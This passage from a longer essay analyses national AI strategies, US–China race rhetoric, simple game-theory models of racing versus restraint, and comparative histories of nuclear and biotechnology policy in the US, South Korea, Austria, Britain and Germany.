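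Reputation also makes these commitments harder to reverse. A leader who has promised a national AI industry looks weak if they abandon it, and van Lente and Rip warned that shared expectations form "a pattern into which the actors themselves may be locked". Bareis and Katzenbach describe lock-in as a success for a technology's supporters and a risk for politicians who may be unable to deliver what they promised. They present it as a future possibility, and their study doesn't track any of the four countries' budgets to see whether it happened. They also acknowledge that public resistance, lawsuits or the fall of a government could interrupt the process.

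### The same steps in current strategies

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, presents AI as a race for global dominance. It compares AI with an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening together, and recalls America's victory in the space race. It calls the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose", so the only question the White House leaves open is whether America wins.

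The White House says in the plan that the bottleneck is often the slow uptake of AI in large organisations rather than a shortage of models or tools. It blames distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards, especially in sectors such as health care, and therefore wants a "try-first" culture across American industry. The plan treats the pace of adoption as a choice, as Kendall's plans for Britain do.

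Some of the plan's measures would also make it harder for others to take a different course. The White House told agencies with discretionary AI funds to consider each state's AI regulation and to limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. A state that wants strict rules must then weigh them against the risk of losing federal money. The government's *AI Action Plan* website lists three presidential orders dated 23 July 2025, on AI exports, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in government.

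China's State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or "AI Plus", appeared a month later. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats it as a continuation of the 2017 plan that Bareis and Katzenbach analysed. The main commitments in AI Plus are targets written as predictions. Use of smart devices and AI agents "will exceed 70%" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and by 2035 China will have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society. The sentences that set these figures do not specify what the percentages are of. The targets still give officials something to plan for, because the State Council addressed them to every province and ministry.

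Competition is much less prominent in the Chinese plan than in the American one. The State Council wants China to lead in integrating AI with its economy, but it also calls AI an international public good and proposes to help poorer countries develop it. The plan moves quickly to implementation, with a clause on more public funding, long-term investment, government procurement and new legislation. Ministries then wrote plans for particular sectors, which turned a general prediction about 2035 into immediate tasks for people such as factory managers. The *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls for the selection of 1,000 benchmark enterprises. CSET has also translated similar plans for energy and education.

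The American government added to its AI strategy several times in 2026. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a June memorandum told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies. An executive order the same month set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models, without requiring a licence. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (Wang Daning 王大宁, 2026), an article on China's military news site, says that an early draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, some people in the industry pressed for 14, and the White House settled on 30. Wang writes from the viewpoint of a rival's armed forces, but if the account is right, even a government committed to speed treated the length of a delay before release as negotiable.

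In September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the "Era of Super Intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that an accord with the industry accompanied the order, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Changing the name commits no money, but it builds a claim about the technology's progress into the vocabulary officials use to discuss it.

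### From a European forecast to €20 billion

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) is the clearest example of a forecast leading to funding. In a passage on computing infrastructure, the Commission notes that AI models have progressed from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents. It predicts that "this trend will continue" and expects the next generation to make a leap towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match human abilities across a wide range of complex tasks. Within two pages, this prediction leads to a proposal for "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced processors. The EU's most powerful existing AI facilities have up to 25,000.

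The table shows the Commission's reasoning alongside van Lente and Rip's sequence, with a rough estimate of how hard it would be to change course at each point.

| Step | The Commission's reasoning | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Europe could develop frontier models of its own | Almost none |
| Promise | The next generation will bring a leap in capability | Some embarrassment if the leap fails to come |
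| Requirement | Leading that generation takes far more computing power | Officials must revise their targets |
| Necessity | Gigafactories are essential for competing globally and for strategic autonomy | Leaders must retreat from a public commitment |
| Money | A fund aims to mobilise €20 billion for up to five sites | Small before construction, very large after it |

The forecast alone does not justify the last three steps. Even if much more capable models are coming, Europe could buy access to models that others have trained, and the Commission itself notes that new techniques have made models more efficient. The Commission also argues for building on the grounds that dependence is dangerous, and cites the Covid pandemic and recent geopolitical events. This argument is political rather than technical, but it is serious, because a government that expects AI to match human abilities has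 good reason to worry about relying on foreign suppliers.

The €20 billion is also only a target. It covers public and private investment together, supported by grants and guarantees from the EU budget and member states, and in April 2025 the Commission was still inviting companies to express interest. The smaller "AI factories" had got further. Europalov's *EUs handlingsplan for kunstig intelligens i Europa* records that an amended regulation allowed the EU's supercomputing partnership to set them up from July 2024. By the time of the plan, the EU had chosen 13 of them. It expected investment in these and its supercomputers, including nine new machines, to reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. Lock-in is more likely with the factories, because contracts, buildings and staff last longer than an announcement.

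Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the €20 billion fund in February 2025, two months before the plan appeared. The plan's written forecast therefore cannot have caused that decision, although officials may already have believed it. The forecast could still influence later decisions, such as whether a member state contributes a grant.

### Whether the strategies caused anything

The studies of strategy texts show what governments wrote, and Bucher and colleagues add some evidence of why, but none shows what would have happened without the documents. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) make a stronger causal claim in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, arguing that the different narratives of the United States, China and the EU produce clashing policies and so hinder international cooperation. They may be right, but a narrative and a policy can also have a common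 cause. For example, a country with the world's leading AI companies has commercial reasons both to talk about leadership and to regulate lightly.

Similar stories in many countries are also weaker evidence of a shared belief than they first appear. The EU asked its member states to have AI strategies in place by the middle of 2019, so governments wrote many of the texts in the European study in response to the same request. Guenduez and Mettler suggest that officials also repeat what other governments have written because it makes them harder to blame if the policy fails. Bucher and colleagues found this explanation consistent with their own experience on drafting committees.

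The samples leave out governments that wrote no strategy, which would be the most useful comparison. When Bucher and colleagues collected their documents, nine countries in the European Economic Area had not published one, among them Ireland, Poland and Greece. A researcher could compare what these countries spent on AI over the following years with what similar countries with strategies spent. If there was little difference, the documents probably mattered less than money and industrial capacity. It would also help to know whether strategies for nanotechnology or quantum computing contain the same story, as Bareis and Katzenbach suspect they might. If they do, and if some of those technologies received far less money, the story cannot by itself explain the scale of the commitment to AI.

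American policy since 2018 offers a partial test of lock-in. Bareis and Katzenbach found that the Biden administration kept its predecessor's language of national technological leadership. When Trump returned to office in 2025, he revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day. The rules were easy to reverse, but the ambition to lead the world in AI survived two changes of government. This only partly fits the theory of lock-in, which predicts that the ambition lasts because so many people have invested in it. It may have lasted simply because both parties thought it was right.

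### The judgement that AI was "severely hyped"

In their conclusion, Bareis and Katzenbach wrote that recent advances in AI were "severely hyped" and that governments had added to the hype instead of soberly assessing the risks and potential. As a judgement about capability, this now looks wrong. By June 2026 the American government was arranging to test new models partly because, in Wang's account, they could find and exploit flaws in the systems that run critical infrastructure. Officials who spoke in 2018 of a technological revolution predicted the next eight years better than critics who saw only exaggeration, and a ministry that had planned for modest progress would have been badly unprepared.

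Some of the promises about daily life have fared worse. Germany's 2018 strategy predicted that looking for a parking space would soon be a thing of the past, but drivers there still have to do it. The White House's complaint about slow adoption is further evidence that governments underestimated how long organisations and habits take to change, even where they were right about the direction of the technology.

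Bareis and Katzenbach examined how governments used their forecasts and did not test whether the forecasts were accurate, so the remark about hype was not a finding of the study. They drew on the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, for whom a myth is "neither true nor false" and matters for the hold it has on people. Their method has a gap, since a close reading of rhetoric does not show whether a warning is correct or empty. But because most of their argument does not depend on the forecasts being wrong, it still holds after the progress of the past five years. Governments still present adoption as given while claiming to steer it, and early spending still makes later choices more expensive. If anything, lock-in becomes more likely when the technology works well, because more firms and public services come to depend on it. The Commission may therefore be wrong to build five gigafactories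 even if far more capable models are on the way, as it expects.

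## How talk of an AI race can create the race

Race rhetoric presents AI development as a contest between rivals in which slowing down means losing. It runs through many national AI strategies, and in the United States both main parties use it. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives these remarks as examples of a shared outlook. Unlike a forecast of faster chips, a forecast of a race is about what another government will do, and that government may hear it. If Chinese officials conclude from American speeches that the United States will never slow down, they have less reason to slow down themselves.

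### The talk, the race and the victory

People were already describing AI as a contest when it was far less useful to armies and finance ministries than it is now. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one and those of winning one. Even if nobody races, the talk can do harm by making it harder to decide how to use a powerful technology. Such decisions take long discussion among people who disagree, which becomes difficult once opponents can accuse anyone who urges caution of helping the enemy. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict between states. Victory would concentrate power in the winner's hands.

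Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that there was real competition, noting that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced ambitions for global leadership. A year later, *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, made the related argument that a country had less to fear from falling behind than from a general belief in a race, which could lead every government to deploy unsafe systems.

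More capable AI has changed what winning the race might mean. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that an American monopoly on the most powerful systems could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. They also describe an outcome in which no country wins, because the resulting system escapes human control. A government that takes this possibility seriously sees less to gain from coming first than one that expects AI to remain a weapon it can control.

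### Arms race or innovation race

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter's *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (2025) summarises their study, with Daniel Lambach, of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. They asked whether "arms race" fairly describes what the three powers are doing. In an arms race, as they use the term, unified states seek security by building weapons, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

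The strategy papers don't fit this picture well. They alternate between describing AI as a contest with one winner and as something from which everyone can gain. Governments present themselves as coordinating networks of companies, ministries and universities, and they want economic growth and prestige as well as security. A few passages describe AI as a weapon (one Chinese document mentions "killer bees"), but most describe a technology with broad effects on the economy and society. The economists' term "innovation race", however, leaves out international politics, so Schmid and her co-authors propose "geopolitical innovation race", in which rivals compete for technological supremacy while still cooperating. PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group behind the study, notes that states rarely use their opportunities to cooperate.

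The strategy papers that the summary quotes date from 2017 to 2021, and the summary's complaint that people dangerously exaggerate AI's capabilities has become less convincing since. The American security measures of 2026 bring part of the competition closer to an arms race, even though hospitals and factories use versions of the same models.

The label matters because each one implies something about what the winner gets. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, which economists call general purpose technologies because so many industries can use them. No country won a race for electricity, and latecomers could still buy generators. The comparison may not hold, because companies already use AI to build the next generation of AI, and an early lead in electricity did not speed up further invention in the same way.

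### When belief in a race is enough to start one

British experts who contributed to a Cambridge essay collection in June 2026 warned that the arms race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believed it and acted on it. Whether a forecast of a race can do this depends on what each side would gain and lose, and a simple game shows exactly when it can.

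Suppose two governments each choose between racing and restraint, which means slowing down to make AI safer. The table gives one government's payoff for each combination of choices. The other's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This government races | 3 | 2 |

Each side does best when both restrain. But a government that expects its rival to race should race too, since racing would yield 2 and restraint 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed two thirds.

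A government that is 80% confident its rival will show restraint expects a payoff of 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains itself. If speeches, leaked memos and newspaper columns persuade its leaders that the rival is more likely to race than they had thought, and their confidence falls to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. The government then races, although neither the technology nor the rival's intentions have changed. The rival sees this, becomes less confident of the government's restraint and races as well. The people who claimed that the rival was racing can then cite a real race as proof that they were right.

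The result changes if a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first country to build a very powerful system could dominate the others.

| Confidence that the rival restrains | Restrain | Race, if a lone racer gets 3 | Race, if a lone racer gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Suppose two governments each get 4 if both restrain, 2 if both race, and less than 2 for restraining alone. If racing alone yields more than 4, racing is the better choice whatever a government believes about its rival, so speeches about the rival's intentions make no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would do better by restraining. If racing alone yields less than 4, the game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes from which neither side gains by changing course alone: both restrain,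 or both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the dangers of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, make a race to build it a trust dilemma.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a race is not inevitable. If an agreement imposed a penalty of 2 on any country caught racing alone, the lone racer's payoff would fall from 5 to 3 and trust would matter again. The difficulty would be detecting violations and enforcing the penalty.

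Rhetoric can also change the payoffs leaders expect. If they come to value losing to the rival at −4 instead of 0, they need to be 86% sure that the rival will hold back before they slow down themselves, up from 80%. Warnings about the technology lower that threshold. Leaders who think racing is dangerous might value a race between both sides at 1 and a solo victory at 2, in which case they need to be only 33% sure. Two speakers who agree about China can therefore move a government in opposite directions, one by describing how bad losing would be and the other by describing what might happen to the winner.

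The payoffs in game-theory models of an AI race are invented, and small changes to them can reverse a conclusion. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and a solo victory 4. They then lower the value of a solo victory to 3 and of a mutual race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a lone restrainer still gets 0 in their revised table, so racing does as well as restraint if the rival restrains and better if the rival races. No level of trust would make restraint the better choice. Their argument works only if a solo victory is worth less than mutual restraint, though they give reasons that could justify such a figure, including the chance that the winner loses control of what it built.

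### Which game the United States and China are in

In both kinds of game, two countries can end up racing after politicians in each predicted a race, so researchers cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the prediction helped to cause it. They also need to know how much a country would gain by racing alone, and whether either government would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

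The value of a solo victory depends largely on how long the lead would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would last long, because a rival could steal a trained model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If these arguments are right, the loser would still be able to defend itself, and a solo victory would be worth much less than it seems to people who expect the winner to dominate the world. The strongest counterargument is that AI might improve itself so fast that a lead of months becomes an overwhelming advantage before anyone can copy it. Nobody has observed this, but companies' growing use of AI in their own research makes it harder to dismiss than it was in 2018.

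Evidence about China's intentions mostly points away from an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, saying that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction promoted almost entirely in the West. It also says that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. If so, the US government could change the incentives in much of the race through domestic law, without China's consent.

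These judgements are less independent than they look. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote both of the papers that doubt China is racing, the second with Rendall, and in both they rely on work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) read official texts differently. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, they reconstructed the stories that the American, Chinese and EU governments tell about AI, and concluded that these stories reinforce expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China. They suggest that a desire for status may be one of the causes. This finding is probably compatible with the study that rejected the term "arms race", since Lambach worked on both and governments can compete hard for leadership without treating AI mainly as a weapon.

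*Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal deliberations remain opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from official messages and successive drafts of rules. Hyams (2026) reports in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September 2026 that AI threatens party rule and called for more control. Leaders who fear for their own power have a reason to value mutual restraint, but they might equally decide that they need the best AI to keep control.

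American behaviour is also mixed. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25% fee on all sales. Babic and Wong (2026), who call the "AI race" a misnomer, report that critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. But the loosening is weak evidence about which game the two countries are in, because the sales also suited Nvidia, and lobbying can lead a government to adopt a poor strategy.

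The two countries may be playing different games. Suppose China has the payoffs of a trust dilemma but American leaders believe that a lone winner gets 5. The Americans would then race whatever China does, and China's best reply would be to race too. Peaceful speeches from Beijing would not change this outcome, but evidence that a lead would be short-lived might.

### DeepSeek and the chip that four audiences read differently

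The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated the release, saying it had come out of nowhere and put China in the lead.

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how people discussed DeepSeek in the following months. They used US government statements, articles on Xinhua's website, and posts by members of the public on Reddit and on the Chinese site Zhihu. For each of the four sources, they identified the dominant interpretation, then traced how it linked a political story to something physical, such as a chip or a data centre.

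DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made these to reduced specifications so that it could sell them in China under American export controls. Liu and Widder describe what happened next as a circuit:

1. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, on the grounds that China must not catch up.
2. Nvidia designs a weaker chip that complies with the rules.
3. A Chinese company builds an excellent model with it.
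4. American officials cite that success as a reason for more controls.

A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. An article on Xinhua's website argued that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered for DeepSeek pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users were more interested in Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day.

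The committee's reasoning is hard to disprove for anyone who accepts its premises. Officials could say that the controls were too loose because DeepSeek succeeded, but if it had failed, they could have said that the controls were working and should stay. American officials reasoned similarly about spending. R1 needed far less computing power than people had assumed a competitive model required, which might have weakened the case for enormous data centres, but officials used it to argue for building them faster.

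The case shows that officials fitted one event into stories they already believed, but it is weaker evidence that those stories caused the policies. Whether smugglers were supplying Chinese laboratories through Singapore is a factual question, and if they were, tighter enforcement would make sense even to someone who disliked all talk of a race. Liu and Widder also compare the governments unevenly, setting American official documents against Chinese state journalism, and journalists have more freedom to boast. Nor did the cycle continue as they describe. Eleven months after R1 appeared, Trump approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the one DeepSeek had used.

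### The missile gap

The comparison with Sputnik can be tested, because the panic after the launch included a claim about missile numbers that historians can now check. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and columnists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

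American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of operational Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The usual figure today is four. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by then, so the gap was in America's favour.

Kennedy's government kept building missiles. By 1967, under his successor Lyndon Johnson, the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, most of them the new Minuteman. The Soviet Union overtook that number around the end of the decade and had roughly 1,600 by the mid-1970s. Robert McNamara, defence secretary to both presidents, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He thought the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

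The missile gap story supports the idea of a self-fulfilling forecast, with two qualifications. First, talk of a gap did not create the rivalry. Both countries were developing long-range missiles before Sputnik, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want equality, especially after they backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Second, a mistaken belief cannot explain the whole American build-up, because McNamara told reporters as early as February 1961 that there was no gap. By then the air force wanted the missiles, manufacturers were preparing to make them and Kennedy had promised to restore American strength. The false estimate seems to have contributed to the build-up by creating commitments that remained after it was corrected.

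Rendall and colleagues liken the technology industry's lobbying over China to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The air force of the late 1950s fits that description, since it gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the other services did. But outsiders can check some claims about AI more easily than they could check those about missiles. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so American researchers can download and test the models. Satellites can photograph data centres. A secret government project or a better training method would be much harder to see, and Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

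### What restraint might cost

The rivalry can still be real, and a country that restrains itself while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. Dario Amodei made this argument in a September 2026 essay that also called for slower AI development. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed further, he warned, China could take the lead and either lose control of its AI systems or use them, for example in drones, to dominate democracies militarily.

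In terms of the game, he thinks restraint does a player little harm up to a limit and great harm beyond it. If American companies were nine months ahead, a six-month delay would leave them in front, while a twelve-month delay would leave them three months behind. This position is more careful than the claim that any delay means defeat, and it implies that policy should depend on the size of the lead, which is a question of fact.

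Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a newsletter on education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs defences against Chinese drones and cyberattacks. But he objects that Amodei never explains what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has installed good models in more factories and weapons. A few months' advantage on tests becomes military power only if a country can also find the minerals, build the drones and train the crews. Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it will obey the state that owns it. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei mentions both dangers in his account of a Chinese lead.

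A large American lead could be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to AGI. A lead that gives Washington time for safety work may also make Beijing think it has to act before the lead becomes permanent. Rendall and colleagues think that nuclear weapons would make either country reluctant to start a war over software, but that a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, could still escalate.

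Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, calls the argument about China "a self-serving con". He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own 5% of the world's AI computing power, and says much of their progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. If they advance mainly by copying, he reasons, they will probably slow down when American companies do. Hyams sits on the board of a political fundraising group that supports limits on AI, and his figures don't settle the matter. DeepSeek showed that a company can do a lot with little computing power, and a company that has nearly caught up by copying could keep advancing on its own. But his point about copying suggests that the United States would lose less ground by pausing than it would if the two countries' programmes were independent.

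### The leaders' talks of 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after newspapers quoted Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Paraná (2026) reports in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article for the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, that the presidents discussed AI at length. They agreed to use official dialogues on the subject and to work together to prevent misuse, and spoke of drawing on each other's strengths "rather than guard against each other". American officials said after preparatory talks that the two sides would set up a formal dialogue, possibly with a way of contacting each other about serious AI incidents.

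In that account, neither country commits to slowing down. Paraná expects strategic competition to continue, and describes a cycle in which American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance and Chinese advances then persuade Washington to restrict more. A state magazine has an obvious interest in starting the cycle with American restrictions, though Liu and Widder describe a similar one. In September, the two governments, which had mostly discussed AI as something to win, also began discussing it as something that could go wrong for both.

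Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-November at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Liu and Widder wrote that week that observers expected the two leaders to continue their dialogue, and that people were still asking who was winning. On 1 December, Eli Lifland urged the United States to negotiate an international slowdown, which governments had not yet achieved.

Talks can help in a trust dilemma because both sides prefer mutual restraint, but promises alone may not be enough. In the first version of the game, a country that secretly intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains itself and only 2 if its rival races, so it has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest country does. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this weakness in 1990. Because of it, negotiators would need some way to inspect chips and data centres before a pledge to slow down could raise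 anyone's confidence much. A channel for reporting incidents is easier to trust. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, both governments would want Beijing to know that it was an accident.

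## Why similar technologies took different courses in different countries

Countries that compete over a technology, or buy it from one another, may use it differently. South Korea's first commercial reactor opened in 1978 and came from the American company Westinghouse. South Korea kept building reactors for the next four decades, while American utilities almost entirely stopped ordering them. Austria finished a nuclear power station in 1978 and never switched it on. These differences would be hard to explain if technical logic or rivalry determined what societies do with an invention.

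### Containment in America, development in Korea

Jasanoff and Kim compared the United States and South Korea in *Containing the Atom*. In their account, the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and promised to contain it. Engineers put thick containment buildings around reactors. Congress contained the financial risk in 1957 by limiting how much the industry would have to pay after an accident, and the Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978.

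In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development". Park Chung Hee, the general who took power in 1961, saw science as a way to make the country rich. In 1972 he issued a new constitution to extend his rule, and one article called for promoting science and technology for the sake of the economy. Weapons were also a consideration, since an earlier president, Syngman Rhee, had asked a physicist in 1957 whether Korea could build a nuclear bomb. But the state publicly promised growth, and its law gave less weight to accidents than American law did. In 2001 South Korea raised its liability limit to 50 billion won, then about $40 million, while the American total was $10 billion.

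The two countries reacted differently when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. American regulators tightened their rules, and local residents went to court, arguing that restarting the undamaged reactor next door would harm their mental health. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator did not have to consider this harm. Americans were arguing about whether officials had contained the danger and which harms counted, and they had the same argument over nuclear waste. At a disposal site in New Mexico, officials had to plan permanent markers to stop people in the distant future from digging there by accident.

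South Korean newspapers ran articles on the safety of the country's plants within a week of the Three Mile Island accident, but the government kept building. It treated safety mainly as an engineering problem that Korean expertise would solve. Organised opposition grew after the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 and the end of military rule soon afterwards. In 1988 two planned reactors were much debated in the National Assembly, so the science ministry invited experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to review their safety, and both reactors went ahead. After protests on Anmyŏn Island in 1990 against a planned nuclear waste site, the government dropped the site and set up an organisation to calm public fears.

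Residents of the rural town of Buan also resisted a waste site, and more than 90% of participants in an unofficial local vote in 2004 opposed it. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, a study of the protests, found that the townspeople shared a vision of a good society that never spread to the rest of the country. The government then offered the host region a $300 million subsidy and a yearly fee, and the city of Gyeongju voted to take the waste. The protests moved the waste site but did not change the policy of building reactors.

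Economics may explain much of this without imaginaries. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island because costs had risen, electricity demand was growing more slowly and the country had plenty of coal. South Korea had little fuel of its own, and its state-owned utility could build similar reactors repeatedly. Jasanoff and Kim's account explains what people in each country argued over more convincingly than it explains how many reactors each country built. A comparison of only two countries that differ in so many ways can't show how much each cause contributed.

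The American government now wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. South Korea gets roughly a third of its electricity from reactors and plans to build more.

### The power station Austria never opened

According to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, construction of Austria's plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, began in 1971 and cost several billion schillings. A television advertisement for the company behind it promised "efficiency and independence". On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected the opening of the plant, a margin of under 30,000 votes out of more than three million. The plant would have opened if 15,000 of those who voted no had voted yes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power.

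A result that close is poor evidence of a deep national aversion to nuclear power. *Embracing the “atomic future” in post-World War II Austria* describes how Austrians welcomed the atomic age after the war as part of a new, progress-minded idea of their nation, and later forgot that they had. Ulrike Felt, an STS scholar at the University of Vienna, lists several factors that had favoured the programme, including Austria's strong history in nuclear physics and the IAEA's presence in Vienna. Concerns about waste and health counted against it, as did the environmental movement.

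Bayer, in a master's thesis that summarises Felt's 2015 study of the case, writes that the anti-nuclear position became stable only after the struggle over Zwentendorf and the Chernobyl disaster. Austrians retold the story on later occasions, such as after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it grew into an imaginary of keeping certain technologies out of the country. They applied it to genetically modified crops as well, and in 1997 more than 1.2 million people signed a petition against them. The national identity was therefore largely a result of refusing nuclear power, though it made later refusals easier. This is a good example of co-production, and it shows why we should be careful about explaining a country's decision by a culture that the decision helped to create.

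Austria still generates no nuclear power, and its constitution has banned it since 1999. Engineers turned the plant into a training centre in 2005, and Parotte (2022) reports that it also produces solar power and hosts music festivals. But Austria imports electricity from neighbours that run reactors, so some nuclear electricity still enters the country.

### What counts as a good test

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff compared the course of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany, all rich democracies with strong science. She explained many of the differences by the countries' civic epistemologies, which she defines in *Civic Epistemologies* as the ways a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge. Two countries may receive the same laboratory results and still disagree about whether a product has been shown to be safe, because their citizens expect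 different kinds of proof.

Jasanoff's article *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) begins with Diane Blood, a British widow who won the right in 1997 to take her dead husband's sperm abroad and conceive his child. The *Daily Telegraph* reported that she had won a fight to bear his child, while the *International Herald Tribune*, an American-oriented paper, reported that she had won a right to use his sperm. Jasanoff reads the British headline as being about family and the American one as being about a consumer's rights. Two headlines prove little, but she finds a similar contrast in the law.

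| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What tends to make a claim credible | Open contests between rival experts, often in court | The judgement of trusted people with a record of public service | Agreement in bodies that represent the main interests |
| Legal basis of abortion | A constitutional right until 2022, now mostly state law | Two doctors' consent, on grounds such as health | A crime in principle, with exceptions that require counselling |
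| Research that destroys embryos | No federal money, but few limits on private laboratories | Allowed under licence in the first 14 days | Banned, though scientists may import older stem cell lines |

Jasanoff also noticed that governments and companies promoted biotechnology as a single revolution in production but divided it into ordinary products, such as drugs and crops, when it came to regulation. They described each product as a small step in humanity's long history of improving nature. Many people took the talk of revolution seriously and wanted a say in where biotechnology was going, but product regulators had no procedure for giving them one. AI companies face the same difficulty when they promise to transform civilisation and then ask regulators to treat their products like other software.

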